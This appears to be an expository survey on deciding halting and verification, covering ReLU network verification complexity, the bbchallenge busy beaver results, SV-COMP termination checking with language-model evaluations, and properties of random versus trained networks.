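Researchers have recently asked related questions about verifying neural networks. They study networks of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verification problem is to decide whether the network's output stays below a threshold for every input in a given range.

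Time limits matter here as they do for Turing machines. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) covers networks with only four units per layer, where each round's output becomes the next round's input. Estimating the worst output over T rounds is NP-hard if T is written as a string of T ones. It is harder if T is written in binary, because 30 binary digits can represent a billion rounds. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable.

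These are worst-case results, and hard networks might depend on weights that fit together exactly. If so, a little random noise could make them easy. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose an instance, changing each of its numbers slightly at random, and averaging the running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite the hard problems that Klee and Minty constructed.

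Noise does not have this effect on exact verification. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds independent noise with standard deviation 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to weights between −1 and 1. He proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

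The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true together. For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if no more than nine tenths of the clauses can be true together. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. With the threshold at 1,900, noise would have to shift the output by 100 to change the answer, and by Soltanalian's bound the average shift is at most about 54. The gap and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the probability of a changed answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula quickly.

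Verification becomes harder when the weights can vary without randomness. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), it falls outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes that includes NP, if the property must hold for every choice of weights within given ranges.

In Soltanalian's model, the adversary still chooses the starting network, and the noise only spreads the probability over a small region around it. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and he notes that training may produce safety margins that allow fast verification.

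## Small Turing machines decided one by one

The theorems about almost all programs describe what happens as programs grow. For very small machines, people can instead list every one and try to decide whether it halts. They have finished this for Turing machines with two symbols and up to five states that start on a blank tape. These machines have a two-way tape, the model for which Hamkins and Miasnikov's question is still open.

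### The busy beaver function

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. This is the busy beaver function again, with size measured in states instead of bits. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide halting for every n-state machine by running it for S(n) steps, since any machine still running after that will never halt. No algorithm can therefore compute S(n) for every n, but people can still prove its value for particular n.

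A machine that runs for a long time and then halts gives only a lower bound on S(n). To prove that no other machine runs longer, one has to show that every other n-state machine either halts no later or never halts. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no five-state machine that halts runs for more steps, so S(5) = 47,176,870. They belong to bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* reported the result in July 2024 and noted that most contributors had no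 traditional academic credentials.

Deciding whether any given five-state machine halts is now easy. The bbchallenge wiki's *TYBR*, a review of the year 2025, describes a simulator that averages two billion steps a second. At that speed, running a machine to the limit would take about a fortieth of a second.

### Tree normal form

In Blanchard and colleagues' version of the model, a table entry can be blank, and a machine halts when it reaches a blank entry. A five-state table has ten entries, each of which is blank or contains one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201, tables. Most of them differ from other tables only in entries that the machine never uses or in the names of the states.

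Tree normal form, which Brady introduced in the 1960s, avoids these duplicates by filling in a table only as the machine needs it. With the states named A to E, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty table. The machine halts at once, because the entry for state A reading 0 is blank.
2. Fill in that entry in every way that makes a difference. The machine can write 0 or 1, and stay in A or go to B. It always moves right, because a machine that moves left first is the mirror image of one that moves right.
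3. Run each new machine. If it never halts, it will never use its remaining blank entries, so this branch of the tree ends.
4. If it halts, fill in the blank entry it has reached in every way, and repeat. A new state always gets the next unused letter, since C, D and E are interchangeable until the machine has entered one of them.

If the first instruction keeps the machine in state A, it moves along the blank tape forever. Such tables make up 4/21, or 19 per cent, of all five-state tables, but only two machines in the tree. The complete tree has 181,385,789 machines, about 1/92,000 of the number of tables. It leaves out tables with no blank entry, which never halt.

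Growing the tree requires knowing which machines halt, so its exact size became known only when the proof was complete.

### The deciders

The project defines a decider as a program that takes a machine, always outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", and is never wrong. Blanchard and colleagues apply a series of deciders, each to the machines the previous one left unknown. The table gives the number of machines each method settled.

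| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram closed position sets | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated word lists | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

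The loop detector runs a machine for a fixed number of steps and records the state and the scanned symbol at each step. If the machine halts in that time, the answer is "halts". Otherwise the detector looks for a block of the record that occurs twice in a row. This alone does not prove that the machine loops, because it might read a different symbol the next time, so the detector also compares the position of the head at the start of the two blocks. Two cases prove a loop:

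- The head is on the same square both times. The two blocks then write the same symbols on the same squares, so the machine must go through a third identical block, and so on forever.
- The head is as far right as it has ever been both times, and further right the second time. The squares ahead are blank in both cases, and behind its starting point the second block reads only what the first block or it has written. The third block finds the same symbols, shifted to the right. The mirror image of this case works too.

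The machine that prints 010101 forever, which the Hamkins–Miasnikov procedure leaves undecided, is an example of the second case. It alternates between states 1 and 2, always reading 0 on a new square. About 86 per cent of the loops that the detector found shift along the tape in this way.

The n-gram method handles machines whose behaviour never repeats exactly. It records only the state, the scanned symbol and the n symbols on either side, rather than the whole tape. It collects every such local configuration that could follow from those it already has.

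Suppose n is 3 and the machine is in state B, scanning a 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. Following its table, it writes 1, moves right and enters state C. In the new picture, the machine is in state C, scanning a 1, with 111 to its left. To its right are two 0s and a third symbol that the old picture did not include. The method keeps a list of strings that the head may have left on that side earlier. For each string on the list that begins with 00, it adds the resulting picture to its collection. When the list grows, the method goes back over the old pictures.

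With five states and n = 3, there are at most 5 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 640 pictures, so the process must stop. The collection then contains every picture that occurs in the real run, and usually some that never occur. If no picture leads to a blank table entry, the machine never halts. If one does, the method can't decide, because that picture may never occur in the real run. The plain method settled about 5.1 million machines. A version in which each square also stores the head's states on its recent visits there settled most of the other 900,000.

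The remaining deciders also work with a set of tapes larger than the real one but easier to describe. The method of repeated word lists, for example, treats a block repeated several times in a row as if it could occur any number of times. The automata methods describe the set with a finite automaton, which is a pattern recogniser with a fixed amount of memory. The weighted version adds a running count. Finding a suitable automaton sometimes took weeks of computing, but checking one is quick, so the formal proof contains 40 ready-made automata and only checks them.

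### Individual proofs and the formal check

Loop detection and the n-gram method together leave 6,837 machines unsettled, fewer than one in 26,000. The last 13 needed individual proofs. Ten of them belong to two families of five similar machines each. The other three are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, who listed them among 43 unsolved machines in 2003. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt if they ever got out of sync. Skelet #17 was the last to be settled, with a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines.

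Skelet #1 eventually enters an ordinary shifting loop with a period of about 8.5 billion steps, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no detector that simulates the machine step by step would ever find the loop.

Earlier work on small machines was hard to check. Brady examined the last four-state machines on long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they never stop. Georgiev's program consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their whole proof, including the listing of the machines, in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks formal proofs. Coq checks it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file that contains the statement and its definitions.

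If a five-state machine is still running after 130 steps, the guess that it will never halt is nearly always right. Of the machines in the tree still running at that point, about one in 10,700 eventually halts. Of those still running after 4,100 steps, about one in 727,000 does. However, the longest-running exception takes more than 47 million steps to halt.

### Six states

The tree of six-state machines has about 33 billion members. The bbchallenge wiki publishes lists of holdouts, the machines that nobody has yet settled.

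| Date | Holdouts | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 | included |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 | included |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 | included |
| 7 June 2024 | 12,325 | some removed |
| 1 March 2025 | 3,571 | some removed |
| 28 February 2026 | 1,214 | removed |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 | removed |

Two machines are equivalent here if settling one also settles the other. The later lists keep only one machine from each equivalent group, so part of the fall in holdouts since June 2024 comes from a change in counting. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, the 608 holdouts of 30 October 2026 represent 1,303 machines. This full count is the one to compare with the 33 billion, and it is about one machine in 25 million, down from about one in 23,000 in May 2023.

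Simulation alone cannot decide the remaining machines. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report, records that in February 2026 a contributor found a six-state machine that halts after 30,505,241,149,212 steps. The record for six states is far beyond direct simulation, with S(6) known to be larger than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. To prove that such machines halt, contributors work out rules that summarise enormous numbers of steps.

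Contributors increasingly use AI systems to settle holdouts, especially the last thousand six-state machines. In October 2026, a contributor used GPT-6 and another AI system, Aristotle, to prove 22 of the 59 remaining holdouts among machines with two states and five symbols, and a check in Rocq confirmed the proofs the following month. The number of holdouts therefore depends partly on how much effort people have made and which tools they have used so far.

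### Antihydra

Some holdouts look hard for a deeper reason. In June 2024, contributors worked out what a six-state machine now called Antihydra does. Its run amounts to the following process:

1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1, but halt if the counter is already 0.
3. Multiply the number by 3/2, round down, and go back to step 2.

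The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, and after these twelve numbers the counter is at 12. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody has proved that this never happens.

If each number were even or odd at random with equal probability, the counter would rise by one half per round on average. Let q be the probability that it ever falls below its present value. It does so immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so q = 1/2 + q³/2. The solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The counter has already passed a billion in simulation, so by this estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts is about 10^(−224,000,000).

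But the numbers are not random, and the estimate is not a proof. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a decades-old open problem about another simple rule that treats even and odd numbers differently. Proving the exact value of S(6) requires deciding whether Antihydra halts, and the project has found more than a dozen other six-state machines of this kind. Similar estimates suggest that some of them do halt. One has an estimated 3/5 chance of entering a loop and a 2/5 chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they note that Brady predicted the same about S(5) in 1990.

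### The unsettled share at each size

Contributors finished listing the seven-state machines in 2025, leaving 85,853,789 undecided. That number fell to 16,949,557 by June 2026, and the wiki's undated summary table now gives 12,765,773. The number of machines in the tree grew by a factor of about 211 from four to five states and about 180 from five to six. If it grows by a factor of about 200 from six to seven, the seven-state tree has roughly 7 trillion machines, of which about one in 500,000 is undecided.

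| States | Machines in the tree | Share that halts | Unsettled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 31% | 0 |
| 3 | 5,417 | 33% | 0 |
| 4 | 858,909 | 29% | 0 |
| 5 | 181,385,789 | 27% | 0 |
| 6 | about 33 billion | not known exactly | about 1 in 25 million |
| 7 | roughly 7 trillion (estimate) | not known exactly | roughly 1 in 500,000 |

The unsettled shares at different sizes are hard to compare, because people have spent more effort per machine on the smaller sizes. Comparing the same methods across sizes is more informative. Loop detection and the n-gram method leave 2 of the 858,909 four-state machines unsettled, or about one in 430,000. At five states they leave one in 26,500, even though Blanchard and colleagues gave them more computing time there. If this continued, a fixed set of deciders would settle a smaller share of machines at each larger size, but two sizes are too few to establish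 a trend.

### Tree normal form and normalized machines

Tree normal form and Rybalov's normalized machines both remove copies that differ only in how their states are numbered. Reading a machine's table is enough to find Rybalov's numbering. Tree normal form instead numbers states in the order the machine enters them, and it ignores table entries the machine never uses. No algorithm can put every machine into tree normal form, because that would require predicting which states the machine will enter.

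The two methods give very different weights to small machines. Among normalized machines, the clones of a two-state machine keep a constant share as size grows. In tree normal form, these clones count as one machine because they differ only in entries the machine never uses, so its share falls from one in 61 at size two to one in 181,385,789 at size five.

Rybalov's proof that no generic algorithm exists for normalized machines relies on the constant share of clones, so it does not carry over to tree normal form. This does not prove that a generic algorithm exists for machines in that form. Tree normal form also keeps some near-copies. For example, 24 of the five-state machines behave like other machines in the tree after their first few steps, so one proof could settle both a machine and its near-copy.

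### Limits of enumeration

Enumeration gives exact answers for small machines, but the answers depend on how the machines are counted. In the tree, 27 per cent of five-state machines halt, counting each machine once. The share of all 16.7 trillion tables that halt would be different, because some machines in the tree stand for many more tables than others. The empty table alone stands for the one in 21 tables whose first entry is blank.

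The results also apply only to machines started on a blank tape. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether that machine halts on it.

A finite list of shares cannot determine the limit as machine size grows, and deciding every machine one by one must fail at some size. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so settling every 25-state machine would settle the conjecture. One 748-state machine halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that this machine never halts, and so cannot prove the value of S(748). Several people have since claimed smaller machines of this kind, with as few as 432 states, and the computer scientist Scott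 Aaronson conjectures that these axioms cannot prove even the value of S(20).

This barrier prevents anyone from settling every machine of a given size. A generic algorithm can leave some machines undecided, so the barrier does not resolve Hamkins and Miasnikov's question about two-way tapes.

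## Termination checking on programs that people write

The bbchallenge deciders must handle every machine of a given size, whereas tools that check ordinary software are used only on programs that people wrote, usually for a purpose. Developers of these tools rely on this difference. Many of the tools search for a few simple kinds of proof, which would work poorly on programs designed to defeat them. Researchers rarely state formally that they assume programs are written by people, because nobody has a good definition of a program that a person would write. They could instead choose a specific collection, such as all the packages in one release of a Linux distribution. But a definition that covered future programs would also have to allow for odd cases, such as code that exploits a security hole.

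The question also differs from the one about small machines, which start on a blank tape. For these tools, terminating means stopping on every possible input. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWM* that running a program cannot settle this, because no finite run proves that a program never stops, and there are usually too many inputs to try them all. Two 32-bit variables alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values.

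### Ranking functions and recurring states

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) discusses a short loop in C. The variable x is always a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and can start at any of these values.

```
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If x starts at an even number, a ranking function proves that the loop stops. A ranking function assigns each state of the program a whole number that gets smaller in every round of the loop but cannot fall below zero. Here x itself is a ranking function, because each round lowers it by 2 and an even number reaches 0 without skipping it. Starting from 10, the loop stops after five rounds.

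If x starts at 5, it goes to 3 and then to 1. The variable can't hold a negative number, so the next subtraction wraps round to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd. Taking 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, so x never equals 0. After 2³¹ rounds, or about 2.1 billion, x is back at 5 and the program is in the same state as before, so it must repeat forever. A checker can prove non-termination by finding such a recurring state. It can also find a set of states that the loop never leaves and in which it never stops, such as the odd numbers here.

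The correct verdict is therefore "does not terminate", although the loop stops on half of all inputs. Mistral Large 3, a language model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrap-around but predicted that x would always reach zero eventually.

Checking either kind of proof only requires looking at one round of the loop, to see whether the number falls or whether an odd number stays odd. Finding the proof is harder. Every terminating program that makes no random choices has a ranking function, namely the number of rounds it has left. A tool that could always find one would solve the halting problem, so tools search limited families of functions, such as weighted sums of the variables.

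Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a loop for which no weighted sum works. As long as x is positive, it subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 5 and y = −3, x rises to 11 before it falls, and the loop stops after nine rounds. The proof has two phases. In the first, −y falls in every round until y is positive, and from then on x falls in every round. (This ignores the largest number that a variable can hold.)

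### Loops with a purpose

Random programs for one-way machines are easy to decide because they usually crash before they do anything. Programs that people write are often easy because the author wanted each loop to finish and had some reason to expect that it would, such as a counter that approaches a limit, a list that gets shorter, or a search that halves the remaining range. Each of these reasons supplies a ranking function. A loop meant to run forever, as in a server that waits for requests, often has no exit, and a checker can see this in the text.

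An author may not have such a reason, though. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is short and has a clear purpose, but nobody knows a ranking function for it or a proof that it runs forever. An author's reason can also be wrong, as it would be for someone who wrote the loop above and forgot about odd numbers. No theorem guarantees that termination is easy to check for programs people write, so researchers have to measure how often it is.

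### The competition

The main measurement is SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, which began in 2012. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules. Each tool gets a program and a property, such as termination, and has 15 minutes of processor time to answer. For termination, it earns or loses the following points:

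- 2 points for a correct "terminates"
- 1 point for a correct "does not terminate", if a separate program confirms the tool's proof
- 0 points for "unknown", or for a correct "does not terminate" without a confirmed proof
- −16 points for a wrong "does not terminate"
- −32 points for a wrong "terminates"

Under this scoring, a verdict raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 94 per cent chance of being right. The answer "terminates" needs no confirmed proof, because few programs can yet check such proofs. A tool can therefore earn points for a well-founded guess, whereas a bbchallenge decider must never be wrong.

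To calculate the final score, the organisers divide the termination tasks into four groups, average the points per task within each group, and weight the groups equally. One group contains only 34 tasks, all about arithmetic on individual bits, while another contains more than 1,600. In 2025, by the competition's formula, a single wrong "terminates" would have lowered a tool's final score by about 548 points in the small group but only about 10 in the largest. In an extreme case from the results in SV-COMP (2026), the tool Graves-CPA earned 1,677 points on the other three groups but lost 115 on the 34 bit-level tasks, and its final score was −994.

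### Language models on the 2025 tasks

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. Of these programs, 65.6 per cent terminate. The programs average 6,080 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has almost 97,000. The prompt explained that wrong answers lose points and that the model could decline to answer. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to describe an infinite run as a graph of program states with a cycle in it. UAutomizer, a leading verification tool, then checked the graph.

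Each model answered 20 times per program. Sultan and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they picked one answer at random. In the second, they picked ten and accepted a verdict only if every answer that gave one agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". They repeated both procedures 100 times and averaged the results.

The table also gives F1 values for single answers. F1 combines the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of all programs of that kind that the model identifies. Its maximum is 1, and "unknown" counts as a mistake.

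| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | | | |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | | | |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | | | |
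| Maximum | 4,079 | | | |

With ten answers per program, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON, but with one answer, both score below UAutomizer. The tools ran on four processor cores for at most 15 minutes, and Sultan and colleagues caution that the resources used by the tools and the models are not directly comparable.

Asking ten times helps the weaker models most, because it turns many of their heavily penalised errors into "unknown". Qwen3-32B's answers disagreed on 23 per cent of programs, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5. It also lowers F1, which gives no credit for answering "unknown". Claude's F1 scores fall to 0.94 and 0.89, while GPT-5's barely change, at 0.98 and 0.96. A program that always outputs "terminates" would have an F1 of 0.79 on the terminating programs and zero on the others, and would lose almost ten points per task under the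 competition's scoring.

PROTON doesn't prove all of its verdicts either. According to Sultan and colleagues, it tries to prove non-termination by searching for a recurring state. If it finds none, it falls back on checks that give high confidence that the program terminates. Some of the gap between tools and language models is therefore between two methods that both give unproven answers.

### Verdicts without proofs

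The models were much better at recognising non-termination than at proving it. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for 41.4 per cent of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 40.7 per cent, and the other models for between 25 and 31 per cent. Most of the failed proofs had the right format but described a run that UAutomizer rejected. By a rough count, GPT-5 lost about 475 points for missing proofs before the weighting of groups, which would account for most of the gap between its score and the maximum. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one.

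The required format is part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked models for a logical condition describing the inputs that make a program run forever. For the loop above, the condition is that x is odd. On 40 short non-terminating programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition in 87 per cent of attempts, while 80 per cent of its graphs were valid. On 40 programs with products and squares of variables, it found the right condition in 77 per cent of attempts. A condition is easier for a person to read than a graph, but the researchers could mark the conditions only because people had already worked out the right answers by hand.

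All five models performed worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly said would terminate had 4,422 tokens on average, while those it wrongly said would terminate averaged 13,492. Its valid proofs of non-termination were for programs averaging 4,874 tokens, and its failed proofs were for programs about twice as long. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the type of program also mattered. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops and recursion, but failed on 15 per cent of the programs that imitate several threads running at once.

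### Results from 2026

The 2026 competition had 2,146 termination tasks, of which 1,346 terminate and 800 do not.

| Tool | Score, 2026 | Share of the maximum (3,734) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 90% |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 70% |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 56% |

The 2026 task set differs from the 2025 one, so a change in a tool's score between the two years doesn't measure progress. Sultan and colleagues finished too late to enter their models in 2026, but the winning version of PROTON already contains a small language model that its developers trained to propose ranking functions.

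Li and colleagues go further in this direction with a tool called Rainfall, in which a language model proposes and a conventional tool checks:

1. Rainfall marks four places in the program where the language model may add code that records a ranking function and states that it falls in every round.
2. It checks that the model has changed nothing else. In one example, the model had replaced x − y with x − 1, which made the loop easy to prove but turned it into a different loop.
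3. It checks that the added statements, if true, would amount to a complete proof.
4. UAutomizer tries to verify the statements. If it fails, Rainfall sends the model a description of the problem, and the model tries again.

Li and colleagues tested Rainfall on 358 terminating programs from SV-COMP, each with a single loop. Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Rainfall proved termination for 333 of them, or 93 per cent, compared with 311 for PROTON. Together the two tools solved 346. A wrong guess by the language model only wastes time, so a "terminates" result is as reliable as Rainfall's checks. But the test included no non-terminating programs, and Rainfall can output only "terminates" or "unknown".

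Bayer and colleagues tested 14 language models without extended reasoning on 500 SV-COMP tasks, 100 of them about termination. In half of the tasks, the program had the property in question. Across all five properties tested, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3 per cent of the programs that had the property and on 92.0 per cent of those that violated it. For violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines, the figure was 77.7 per cent. Four of the 14 models missed more than half of all violations. Models also confused what a program does on some inputs with what it does on all of them, mainly on termination tasks.

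### Limits of the benchmark evidence

Anyone can contribute a task to SV-COMP, but each task needs an expected verdict, so a program whose behaviour nobody can determine cannot count towards the score. An exact simulation of Antihydra, which takes only a few lines of code, would be excluded for this reason. Success rates on these tasks therefore measure how well a method does on programs that somebody has already classified. The number of really different programs is also smaller than 2,328, because about 26 per cent of the 2025 termination tasks belong to one family of software product lines, which are sets of variants built from shared parts.

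The tasks are also public. Before each competition, the organisers run the tools on them and publish the results, so that developers can fix their tools and try again. Language models may have seen the programs in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because models without extended reasoning did much worse, scores fell as programs got longer, and models could state conditions in a format that does not exist online. In a related test on Python programs that Copet and colleagues had translated from C, renaming variables and functions made no difference.

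This evidence makes it unlikely that the models only recalled memorized answers. It does less to rule out partial memorization, because a model that had memorized the short, popular examples best would also score lower on longer programs. Bayer and colleagues did not test for contamination. They consider it unlikely that the training data contained the verdicts alongside the programs, but the public repository contains both.

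The 2,328 tasks were not drawn at random, so the margin of about two percentage points that a random sample of that size would give does not apply to any wider population of programs. A success rate on a list of tasks is also a frequency, not a density, and the two can change in opposite directions as programs grow. A generic algorithm does better on longer programs, while the models' scores fell with length.

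A few tests run a tool on code that companies use, so they don't need programs already known to halt or not. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, ran the tool Pulse^∞ on more than 100 million lines of open-source and proprietary software. It reports only non-termination that it can prove, and it found over 30 previously unknown faults, or about one in every three million lines. The true number may be higher, because a tool of this kind can miss some.

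## How trained neural networks differ from random ones

Programmers wrote the programs in the termination competition, whereas training sets a neural network's weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce errors on data. One pass through a fixed network always ends because it performs a fixed number of multiplications, additions and comparisons. Halting can become undecidable only when a system runs the network in an open-ended loop with external memory, as an AI agent that keeps reading and writing files may do. For a single pass, the question is whether typical cases are feasible to check.

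Trying every input is not feasible. ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, uses networks with 300 units and only five inputs. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

"Typical network" can mean a random network, whose weights are drawn from a specified distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. It can also mean a trained network, whose weights are of the kind training tends to produce. Mathematicians can prove theorems about random networks because the distribution has a formula. The distribution of trained networks depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, and researchers mostly have to study it by experiment. Training usually starts from random weights, so a theorem about random networks describes the starting point and may not hold after training.

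### The worst case

One way to verify a ReLU network exactly is to check every combination of on and off units. A unit is off when its weighted sum is negative and on otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check that case quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

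Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver that avoids going through most of these patterns in *Reluplex* (2017). It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built on the same idea, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of the formula. One way to build such a network is as follows:

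1. For a clause such as "a or not b or c", add up s = a + (1 − b) + c, and compute 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 if all three are false.
2. Add up the results for all clauses. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.
3. Inputs such as 1/2 would allow cheating, because setting every variable to 1/2 makes s = 1.5 in every clause. For each variable x, the network therefore also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

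The formula has a solution exactly when some input reaches the full total in step 2 and gives zero for every variable in step 3. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly. This construction uses precisely matched weights, but by Soltanalian's theorem, hardness doesn't depend on that.

Neither result describes weights drawn entirely at random, or weights that training produces from such a start.

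### Linear regions

The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region on which the network is linear. The number of these regions roughly measures how complicated the network's function is.

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It uses two units and has two linear pieces. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of pieces, so twenty copies in a row have 1,048,576 pieces with only 40 units. This requires precise weights. If each copy peaked at 0.4 instead of 1, its output would never reach 1/2, where the next copy's slope changes, and all twenty copies together would have only two pieces.

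Hanin and Rolnick showed that random networks have far fewer linear regions than this maximum. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they find that the average number of regions along a line through the input space is roughly proportional to the number of units. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they prove an upper bound on the average number of regions that is also far below the maximum. The proof covers random networks, but they argue that the bound should approximately hold during training too. In their experiments, the number stayed small throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped. Trained networks therefore seem to be similar to random ones in this respect.

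A network with few regions along a line can still be hard to check, because the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 100 units divides a plane into at most 5,051 regions, but with 100 or more inputs it can produce 2¹⁰⁰. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers can still work because they usually check only a small range around one image, within which many units never switch.

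### Small changes to the input

A common property to check is robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. Most random networks aren't robust. Daniely and Shacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that, for any fixed input and most Gaussian weights, a small change to the input can change the network's answer. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed this condition for two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths are polynomially related.

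The 2021 proof shows that, in a fairly large region around an input, a wide random network is very close to linear. When a linear function has many inputs, a relatively small change to them can easily change its answer. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d inputs, each about 1 in size, and the answer depends on whether the sum is positive. The input is then a point about √d from zero. With random weights, the boundary between the two answers is usually less than one unit away. For the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, √d is about 55, so a change of less than 2 per cent of the input's length is usually enough to change the answer. For the 150,528 numbers of a standard photograph in image recognition, a change of about a quarter of one per cent is usually enough.

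In 2025, Daniely published a proof for random convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* followed in 2026.

These theorems show that robustness resembles Post's puzzle, in which the answer is "no" for almost every random instance. A program that always outputs "not robust" would be right about nearly all large random networks. Researchers first noticed the lack of robustness in trained networks, so ordinary training does not remove it. But developers can train networks to be robust, and the program would often be wrong about those networks.

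### A preference for simple functions

Random weights don't produce all functions equally often. One example is a single unit with two inputs, x and y, each −1 or 1, that answers "yes" if b + vx + wy is positive. The weights b, v and w are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and the same variance. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four possible inputs. Six of them depend on at most one of the two inputs, and each occurs 10.8 per cent of the time. Another eight depend on both, such as "x and y", and each occurs 4.4 per cent of the time. The last two, which test whether x and y are equal or different, never occur, because no single unit can compute them.

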